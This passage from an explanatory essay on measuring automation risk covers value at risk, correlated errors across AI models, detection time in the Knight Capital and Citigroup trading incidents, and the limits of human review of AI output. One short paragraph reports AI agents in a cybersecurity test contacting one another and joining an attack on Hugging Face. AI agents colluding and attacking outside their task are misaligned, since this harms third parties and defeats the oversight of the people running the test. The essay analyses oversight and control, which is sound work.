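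Acerbi and Tasche argue that a measure without all four properties does not deserve to be called a risk measure, and compare using one to measuring temperature with a barometer. This seems too strong. Value at risk correctly measures what it is defined to measure, and a firm budgeting for a fairly bad year may want exactly that. Coherence is also not enough to make a measure useful. Maximum possible loss and expected loss are both coherent, but in the invoice example maximum possible loss cannot be used to rank the arrangements, and expected loss does not show how large the losses are in a bad year.

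The property about multiplying outcomes is also disputable. A $20 million loss may be more than ten times as bad as a $2 million one if it would put the firm out of business. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses a measure without this property to control AI agents. Before an agent takes a risky action, the system prices it based on how much capital the firm would need to hold in reserve. If the price fits within the remaining budget, the system allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action or refers the matter to a person. Chen chose a measure that gives consistent results as an agent takes one action after another, which matters more in that setting than strict proportionality. The budget covers a series of individual actions, so it cannot be compared with a yearly figure like those for the invoice firm.

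### A value at risk for automated security work

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses value at risk to assess whether a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, would profit from using large language models to help investigate alerts. The paper simulates the return on investment for each option 10,000 times, varying inputs such as the model's accuracy, the number of alerts and the time analysts spend on them. It then reports the value at risk at 10%, which is the loss that marks the start of the worst tenth of outcomes.

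In the most cautious scenario, analysts work with the model but discover its mistakes only after finishing a task, and have to redo it. The value at risk exceeds half of the upfront investment in almost every case examined. Under full automation, most cases remain profitable even at the edge of the worst tenth of outcomes, including many with high upfront costs. By this measure, full automation is the safest choice as well as the most profitable.

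The simulation assumes, however, that someone catches every wrong answer. Casoria and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected mistake could let an attacker in, and that this risk grows under full automation because nobody reviews the outputs one by one. They calculate separately that, at $10.22 million per breach (the US average they cite), full automation with their most accurate model would stop paying for itself if such breaches occurred more often than about once every seven years. They advise centres to automate fully only if they can keep breaches rarer than that.

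Adding breaches to the simulation as random events would hardly have changed its value at risk. The model's costs and savings are daily, and a breach every seven years happens on about one day in 2,600, far too rarely to affect where the worst tenth of days begins. A yearly calculation could also understate the problem. If the centre had a 5% chance of a breach each year, all the years with a breach would fall within the worst tenth, and the value at risk would be the same even if a breach were ten times as expensive. Expected shortfall over the same tenth would include half the cost of a breach, or about $5 million.

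## Why average and worst-case loss come apart

In the invoice example, full automation makes the fewest routine errors but loses the most money in a bad year. The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect the same pattern in real systems. Organisations often automate a task because software makes fewer mistakes at it than people do, which lowers the average loss. But copies of one system tend to fail together, can act faster than people notice, and often control far more money or equipment than one employee does. A single fault can therefore do much more damage than one person's mistake.

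Losses usually become extreme only when errors are related, nobody stops the system early, and the system has the authority to do a lot of damage. Unrelated errors produce small, steady losses. Stopping the system after its first wrong action limits the damage, as does a $100 spending limit. Automation does not always have the larger worst case, because people can also make the same mistake together, and some of them have a great deal of authority.

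### Errors that occur together

Suppose an organisation makes n decisions a year, and each has the same probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are related. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly number spreads around that average, does depend on how they are related:

Variance of the number of errors = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. Each decision has a variance of p(1 − p), so together they contribute np(1 − p) to the total variance. Each decision also forms a pairing with each of the n − 1 others, and each pairing adds r × p(1 − p). With 100,000 decisions there are about 10 billion pairings, so even a very small correlation can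 add a lot to the total variance.

The fully automated invoice firm handles 100,000 invoices a year with a routine error rate of 0.8%, so it expects 800 errors annually. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year is from that average.

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Standard deviation at $500 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 28 | $14,000 |
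| 0.001 | 800 | 283 | $142,000 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 891 | $446,000 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 2,817 | $1.4 million |
| 1 | 800 | 8,908 | $4.5 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in practice. If one invoice is wrong, the chance that any other given invoice is wrong rises from 0.8% to about 1.8%. Yet this correlation makes the standard deviation about 32 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

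When errors are independent, the share of wrong invoices varies less as the number of invoices grows. But with a correlation of 0.01 between errors, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 0.9 percentage points, however many invoices are handled. That is more than the error rate itself.

The variance also doesn't determine the worst case. One firm might have about 355 errors in four years out of five and about 2,580 in the fifth. Another might have about 710 errors in 99 years out of 100 and about 9,660 in the remaining year. Both average 800 errors with a standard deviation of about 891, but the second firm's worst year has almost four times as many errors. To tell the two firms apart, an analyst has to know what makes errors occur together and how far that cause can spread.

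Under full automation, the invoice firm's systematic fault misdirects 4,000 payments in 2% of years. This amounts to a correlation of only about 0.0035, averaged over all pairs of invoices in a year. The fault still costs $20 million when it occurs, partly because each misdirected payment loses $5,000, ten times the cost of a routine error.

### How similar AI systems' errors are

Errors within one system are likely to be related. If the software misreads a supplier's new invoice layout, it will probably misread the next invoice in that layout too, and every copy of the software will do the same. Ten clerks might misread the layout in different ways, or one might ask the supplier.

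Most available measurements compare different models on the same question, so they do not give a value of r for one system handling many cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. It considered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree by being right. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. On average, the models picked the same one 60% of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

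Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A firm that buys a second leading model as a backup may therefore get less protection than it expects.

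The same problem affects voting among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote and got 84.3% right, less than the 90.5% the best model got alone. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But in this test, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote count did not show which one.

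Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. An AI that checks another AI's payments would tend to miss the errors that both make.

Related errors can also affect people outside the firm. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably too weak for any sensible employer to interview, so the 20% doesn't measure wrongful refusals. But the result does show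 that applying to more employers helps much less when their models rank applicants similarly.

Economists and philosophers call the widespread use of one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even when each firm sensibly chooses it as the most accurate tool available, because its errors correlate across firms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the result as showing that independent evaluators can do better than a shared algorithm, even though each evaluator is noisier.

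*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is more sceptical, and questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. But it concludes that using several algorithms is better for gathering information, provided that the single shared algorithm is no better than each of the others. Whether a firm can meet that condition depends on the task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, which would let a firm diversify without losing accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder with the most accurate language models.

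The three subsidiaries in the previous section had independent faults. If they all used the same software and a faulty update reached them together, the yearly chance of a fault in the group would fall from 5.9% to 2%, but a year with a fault would cost $61.2 million. The expected loss would still be $2.4 million. The 95% value at risk would fall from $21.2 million to $1.2 million, so the group would look much safer by that measure even though a single fault could now hit all three subsidiaries.

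Separate copies can also influence one another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI set AI agents to work independently on a cybersecurity test in July 2026, but roughly 1,200 of them contacted one another, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their communication gave them a reason to act alike besides anything they shared from training, so multiplying their separate chances of misbehaving would have badly understated the risk.

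### How much happens before someone stops it

Related errors become expensive if they continue. As in the invoice example, the loss from a systematic fault is roughly:

Loss = actions per day × detection time in days × average loss per action

The formula does not include the routine error rate, so making the system more accurate on ordinary invoices barely reduces losses in a bad year.

| Invented example, full automation | Expected loss per year | Loss in a year without a fault | Loss in a bad year |
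|---|---|---|---|
| As before | $800,000 | $400,000 | $20.4 million |
| Half as many routine errors | $600,000 | $200,000 | $20.2 million |
| Fault noticed in 1 day instead of 10 | $440,000 | $400,000 | $2.4 million |
| Both changes | $240,000 | $200,000 | $2.2 million |

Halving the error rate saves $200,000 a year. Noticing the fault in one day saves an average of $360,000 a year and removes almost nine-tenths of the loss in a bad year. Noticing it that quickly would bring the cost of a bad year under full automation slightly below the AI-assisted firm's $2.6 million and only a little above the human-only firm's $2.0 million.

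The firm might still choose to improve accuracy, because it would see the savings every year, while faster detection saves nothing in 98 years out of 100. A manager who paid for faster detection would probably see the expense and no savings.

Measuring detection time in days can be misleading, because the loss depends on how many actions the system completes before someone stops it. Suppose the software held invoices back and paid a month's worth, about 8,000, in a single batch. Even if someone noticed a fault the same afternoon, the firm would already have misdirected $40 million. A fast system can also complete many actions before the first check.

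A fault can also disable the alarm meant to reveal it. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK, this happened at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2021. Staff had switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off others with it, including the check for duplicate orders. The system then generated about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The firm's monitoring teams received no alert, because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent one, and the exchange noticed first. By the time staff cancelled the original order, up to 18 minutes after the exchange noticed, the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that would take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange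 noticed.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, the trading firm discussed earlier, met all of these conditions except that the fault did not at first affect every machine. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after its automated order system ran out of control for about 45 minutes, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The system was a conventional trading program, but it made and carried out decisions without a person approving each one.

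The program split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. In the days before the incident, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the old code. The new code reused the setting that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code began sending orders to the market and could not detect when the customers' orders were complete.

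In 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost an average of about $115 per trade. That is less than a routine error costs the invoice firm, but the number of trades made the total loss enormous.

Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before it cost anything. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team tried to find the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made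 things worse, because the old code then started running on those servers too.

Detection time includes the time spent diagnosing a problem as well as the time it takes to notice it. At Knight, people saw that something was wrong as the market opened, but they kept diagnosing it while the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm that decides this in advance can stop the system before looking for the cause.

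The program also had much wider authority than Knight had intended. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

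Seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly until staff intervened, which shows that one faulty copy of a system can be enough to cause a disaster if it repeats its error quickly and nothing limits what it can do. Having many identical copies adds a different danger because one change can reach all of them, though this would have helped Knight if its staff had made the right change.

### Losses that cannot be undone

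The average loss per action depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the action. Knight held real shares after its mistaken trades and lost about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions. If the invoice firm's bank could recover half the misdirected money, a bad year under full automation would cost $10.4 million instead of $20.4 million, even though the software would make the same mistakes.

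Srivastava and Sah expect automation to increase expected loss more steeply where failures are irreversible, as in robotic surgery, than where someone can correct them later, as with content recommendations. They leave measuring the difference to future work. Their expectation suggests that checking a decision before it is carried out is most useful when a failure can't be undone. A weekly review of recommendations may be enough if the worst result is an unsuitable film, but a weekly review of surgery would be too late to prevent harm to the patient.

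Delay can also make an action harder to reverse. A bank may be able to stop a misdirected payment on the day it leaves but have little chance of recovering it two weeks later, after the recipient has emptied the account. Slower detection then increases both the number of misdirected payments and the loss on each one.

### Why a few losses can dominate

The detection formula multiplies three quantities, which makes very large losses more likely than if it added them. If a fault affects three times as many actions a day as usual, lasts three times as long and causes three times the loss per action, the total loss is 27 times as large. Faults that are hard to notice may also spread furthest, in which case the three quantities would tend to be large together.

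Losses of this kind may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. A common mathematical example is:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α, for losses of at least m

Suppose the smallest possible loss from a fault, m, is $1 million and α is 1.5. Then about 3.2% of faults cost more than $10 million, and 0.1% cost more than $100 million. The average loss is $3 million, and a tenth of that comes from the faults that cost more than $100 million. A firm could record hundreds of faults without seeing one this expensive, and would then probably underestimate even its average loss.

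The invoice example uses a single detection time, which hides this problem. Suppose nine out of ten faults last five working days and the tenth lasts 55. The average is still ten days, so the expected loss is still $800,000 a year. But most faults now cost $10 million, and one in ten costs $110 million. With a 2% yearly chance of a fault, the larger loss would occur about once in 500 years.

Some firms have had later losses far exceed earlier ones. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. Its disaster ten months later lost about 61 times as much. After the first incident, Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Citigroup's London firm lost $2.7 million in a trading incident in May 2018 and $48 million in another four years later. Two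 pairs of incidents are far too few to establish how losses are distributed, but they show why a firm should not treat its worst loss so far as the worst it could suffer.

### A person's mistake at Citigroup

One objection to the whole argument is that people also cause extreme losses. Citigroup's $48 million loss is a good test because it began with a person's decision. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares and created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates UK financial markets.)

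The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked a figure that normally shows the total value, but the price data was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other figures on the screen were correct, but the trader did not check them.

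A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed a person to override, without reading the whole list. This is an extreme example of a human check failing because the person does not pay attention.

The trader could not override the hard limits, which blocked 58 of the 349 stock orders. Those 58 were worth $248 billion, or 56% of the total. Further checks raised the amount blocked to $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm ran. After about 11 minutes the trader saw from a separate risk report that something was wrong and went back to the order. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes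 after placing it.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mistake | A technician missed one of eight servers | A trader typed an amount in the wrong field |
| Intended action | Fill 212 small customer orders | Sell $58 million of shares |
| Time until someone stopped it | About 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Effect of automatic limits | None stopped the faulty program | Blocked $255 billion before trading and suspended $163 billion during it |
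| Result in the market | Unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion | $1.4 billion of mistaken sales |
| Trading loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

Detection time still mattered at Citigroup. When the trader cancelled the order, another $24.6 billion of sales could have gone ahead without any control suspending them. Citigroup lost about 3.4 cents for every dollar of shares it sold by mistake. At that rate, it would have lost more than $800 million on the remaining sales, and the actual loss would probably have been higher because larger sales tend to push prices down further. The firm was lucky that the trader looked at the report. One monitoring team, covering for absent colleagues, did not raise the alarm over 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

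The FCA and the PRA also fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million, which was more than its trading loss. Both regulators criticised the lack of a hard limit on the total value of an order. The firm's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the 2022 setting of $4 billion would have blocked the entire London order.

The Citigroup case supports the objection in one respect, because having a person make the decision did not prevent a very large mistake. But the trader could hardly have sold shares in hundreds of companies across 13 countries within minutes without software to carry out the order. Knight's disaster also began with a person's mistake, and in both cases automation made the problem spread quickly. The enforced limits and slower execution at Citigroup seem to explain much of the difference in losses, although the firms, the faults and the markets also differed. Both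 cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

People who work without AI can also share a point of failure. The human-only invoice firm loses only $2 million in a bad year because, in the example, the fraudster deceives just one of its ten clerks. If the fraudster instead changed the bank details in a supplier list that all ten clerks use, the firm would misdirect 400 payments a day and lose $10 million over five days, in addition to the usual $1 million in routine errors. If nobody noticed for ten days, the firm would lose $21 million that year, slightly more than under full automation.

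## How much protection a human check gives

The AI-assisted invoice firm loses only $2 million to a systematic fault because its approvers notice the fault within a day. The example assumes they are this quick, and a real firm would need some reason to believe its own approvers would be.

### Catching an error and noticing a fault

A reviewer has two jobs. The first is to catch individual wrong decisions, and the catch rate measures how often this happens. The second is to notice when many decisions are wrong in the same way and get someone to stop the system. How quickly the reviewer does this determines the detection time.

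An approver who is good at catching individual errors may still fail to report the fault that causes them. Suppose an approver catches nine in ten misdirected payments but corrects each one without asking why there are so many. If the fault runs for ten days and misdirects 4,000 payments, 400 still get through and the firm loses $2 million. A colleague who catches only half of them, but calls the software team after catching the third, would let through about three payments, worth $15,000 in total.

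In theory, a reviewer should notice a fault easily because they get so many chances. Suppose the reviewer has a 1% chance of spotting a problem with each misdirected payment. If those chances are independent, the probability that a day's 400 payments all go through unnoticed is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%. On average, the reviewer would notice after about 100 payments, a quarter of the way through the day.

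But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If the software reads the account number from the wrong field and shows approvers that same number, the 400th payment looks as normal as the first, so checking it adds almost no protection. The protection depends on whether approvers can see information that the fault has not affected, such as the account number the firm used for that supplier last year.

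### Why catch rates don't simply multiply

A firm with a weak check may add another one. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of wrong decisions, it is tempting to conclude that both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In general, though, the calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the reviewers' misses are independent. It will usually be higher, because the errors that get past one person tend to be the hard ones, both reviewers may be reading the same screen, and the second may check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

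In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) devoted a chapter to dependence between people's actions and estimated how often a checker fails to detect someone else's error. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), uses five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026) give its formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, where k is the chance that the second person fails when working independently. The last three columns of the table show the results for two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors.

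| Dependence | Chance the second fails after the first has failed | Second misses | Both miss | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 90% |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In effect, the second reviewer copies the first with probability a and otherwise checks independently. When both reviewers have the same miss rate, a is also the correlation between their misses, written r in the variance formula for errors.

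Under high dependence, improving the second reviewer helps very little. If training cut that person's own miss rate from 10% to 1%, the chance that both reviewers miss an error would only fall from 5.5% to 5.05%. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate would cut it to 2.3% without improving anyone's skill. A firm might do that by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by having the second reviewer confirm bank details with the supplier instead of reading them from the same screen. High dependence also limits the benefit of adding reviewers. The chance that three reviewers all miss an error would be about 3% if each were highly dependent on the one before, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

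The weights themselves are little more than conventions. Yang and Park report that the original values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. If the first action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of them, then:

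a = (m − wk) ÷ [w(1 − k)]

Yang and Park's eight example pairs of actions gave values from 20% to 100%. These values are very rough because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and because they assumed k to be 0.1% when they couldn't measure it. Every pair listed had at least one joint failure, which also favours high estimates. The same person performed both actions, so the values don't directly describe two reviewers. The preliminary results suggest that dependence is weaker when the actions use different parts of the control interface, which would fit the advice to give reviewers different information.

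Dependence can also be negative. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, note that one error may make success at the next step more likely, as when a reviewer who knows that a colleague is careless looks harder. The THERP formulas can't represent this because they never give a value below k. But nuclear analysts tend to worry more about underestimating the chance of failure. Some set a minimum for the chance that every human action in a series fails, since multiplying small probabilities can give an implausibly small result if the model has overlooked a common cause.

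### How well people check AI

Reviewers can depend on the AI as well as on each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, while under-reliance causes delays and wrongful refusals. A firm can't measure either by counting how often its reviewers agree with the AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time, and someone who approved everything would agree 100% of the time.

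*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

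| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result can depend on whether people or the AI are more skilled at the task. In one study, the AI alone was right about fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing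 people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a human approver makes an accurate AI more accurate. It is much weaker evidence about rare losses, because the experiments measured average performance. A person who lowers accuracy from 73% to 69% on ordinary days may still be worth employing if they would notice within an hour that the AI had begun to get everything wrong. The averages can't show how likely that is. The experiments also predate today's models, and their tasks may not resemble the ones firms automate.

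*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the questions where GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The 5.3-point figure matters more for a human check, because there is no error to catch when the AI is right.

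Their results also suggest a limit on how many errors those reviewers could have caught. Across a broader set of questions, the model was wrong on about 31%, but it was wrong while a majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9%. Even if those people had always known when to trust themselves over the model, they could have corrected fewer than a third of its errors. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts might do considerably better.

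### Evidence that people share with the AI

People sometimes miss an AI's errors because they rely on the same evidence as the AI. For example, an old account number in a supplier's record can mislead both the software and the clerk who checks the payment against that record.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model yes-or-no decisions by people who count such shared evidence twice. Each side's evidence gives it a score, the log of the odds in favour of yes. A person who ignores the overlap adds the scores together:

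Combined score = person's score + β × AI's score

Here β is the person's trust in the AI, where 1 means full trust with no discount, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the model, a more capable AI can make this person less accurate when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust, that means the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

The damage from this double-counting can be small, however. Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone, fully trusts an AI that is right 63% of the time, and already knows 80% of the AI's evidence. By the model's formula, the AI's advice would lower that person's accuracy only to about 75.4%. For a firm that wants an independent check, the overlap in evidence may be a bigger concern than the double-counting. An earlier paper by the same group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, shows that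 if an AI improves by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool, the expected overlap stays the same, so the reviewer does not become a more independent check.

Kong and colleagues then applied their model to data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, though GPT-4o, the stronger model, did better alone than with a worker. The workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have, so reviewers don't always defer to AI.

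Under-reliance raises the expected loss if the AI is the better judge, because a sceptical reviewer routinely rejects good advice. But it may lower the worst-case loss, because the same scepticism can prevent a very large loss when the AI goes wrong. Kong and colleagues find something similar in their model, where some distrust can protect a person who double-counts evidence.

### Noticing a fault requires feedback

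Those experiments mostly concern single errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people notice a systematic fault. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to see whether people still followed its advice.

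| | After consistently right advice | After consistently wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% followed | 21% followed |
| People did not see the correct answers | 38% followed | 48% followed |

People learned to distrust the bad assistant when they got feedback, but without it they showed no sign of noticing that its advice was always wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so a reviewer who never sees such evidence has little reason to become more careful.

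Four conversations is a short run, and the questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. An invoice approver can at least look up an account number, but approvers often don't learn which of their approvals were wrong. In the invoice firm, they may find out only when an unpaid supplier calls, so detection could take as long as the supplier waits before calling. Phoning a few suppliers each afternoon to ask whether their money had arrived would give the approvers feedback much sooner.

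Reviewers also have to be willing to stop when they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. If reviewers behave similarly, a "hold" button will not help much, because they will rarely feel unsure enough to press it.

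### What approving does to the approver

A good reviewer may no longer be good a year later. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise automation practise the underlying task less often, so their skills fade and they know less about what the system is doing. They are then least prepared for the unusual cases where they most need to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

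Mitchell and colleagues expect AI agents to make human checks weaker. An agent can take many steps faster than a person can read about them, and its explanation may not match what it did. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents already take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's actions match its plan. If developers train a system on users' approvals, careless approvals could also teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that weaken later checks further. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

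Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired reviewer still has to read them and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that well-trained AI will no longer need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on human preferences is a poor solution if people prefer agreeable answers that make them less critical.

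The reply about adaptation seems the weakest, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted within a few conversations when they saw the correct answers. The paper is also a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports or short studies. It gives good reasons to expect a catch rate to fall over time, but no estimate of how quickly.

Several of its remedies would reduce dependence directly. Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the AI's, which makes copying harder. They can also keep up their skills by regularly doing the task without AI. A firm can make sure that nobody who benefits from an approval is responsible for giving it. The paper also recommends planting known errors in the AI's work. To test both of a reviewer's jobs, a firm would need to plant some isolated errors and, separately, a run of identical ones,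 then time how long someone takes to raise the alarm.

### Michigan's fraud determinations

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare real-world comparison. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The system decided some cases alone, and staff had some involvement in others. The agency later reviewed both groups and reversed a large share of the decisions in each.

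The published reversal rates look inconsistent because they cover different groups at different dates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the interim figure for cases with staff involvement. The other rows come from totals the agency released earlier and later.

| Group | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
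|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff involved, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups, final | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-repeated 93% reversal rate comes from the first batch of computer-only cases. If the final computer-only group includes that batch, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the remaining cases, bringing the overall rate down to 85%. The agency also seems to have reclassified some cases, because in May 2017 it expected to review about 28,000 with staff involvement and the final total was lower. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 85% reversal rate for computer-only cases and the 44% rate for cases with staff involvement.

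These percentages measure how many of the accusations that went out were wrong. They don't show that staff caught about half of the errors, because a catch rate depends on how many wrong accusations staff stopped beforehand. Suppose the computer flagged 100 people in each group and 85 of the flags were wrong. If staff approved all 15 correct flags and 44% of their accusations were wrong, they would have let through about 12 wrong ones and stopped the other 73, a catch rate of 86%.

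That calculation assumes that the two groups started with the same share of wrong flags, which is doubtful. Staff may have received cases with clearer evidence, or cases in which the claimant had answered the agency's questions. If only 44% of the flags they received were wrong initially, they may have caught none of the errors. Assigning cases to the two groups at random would have resolved this doubt.

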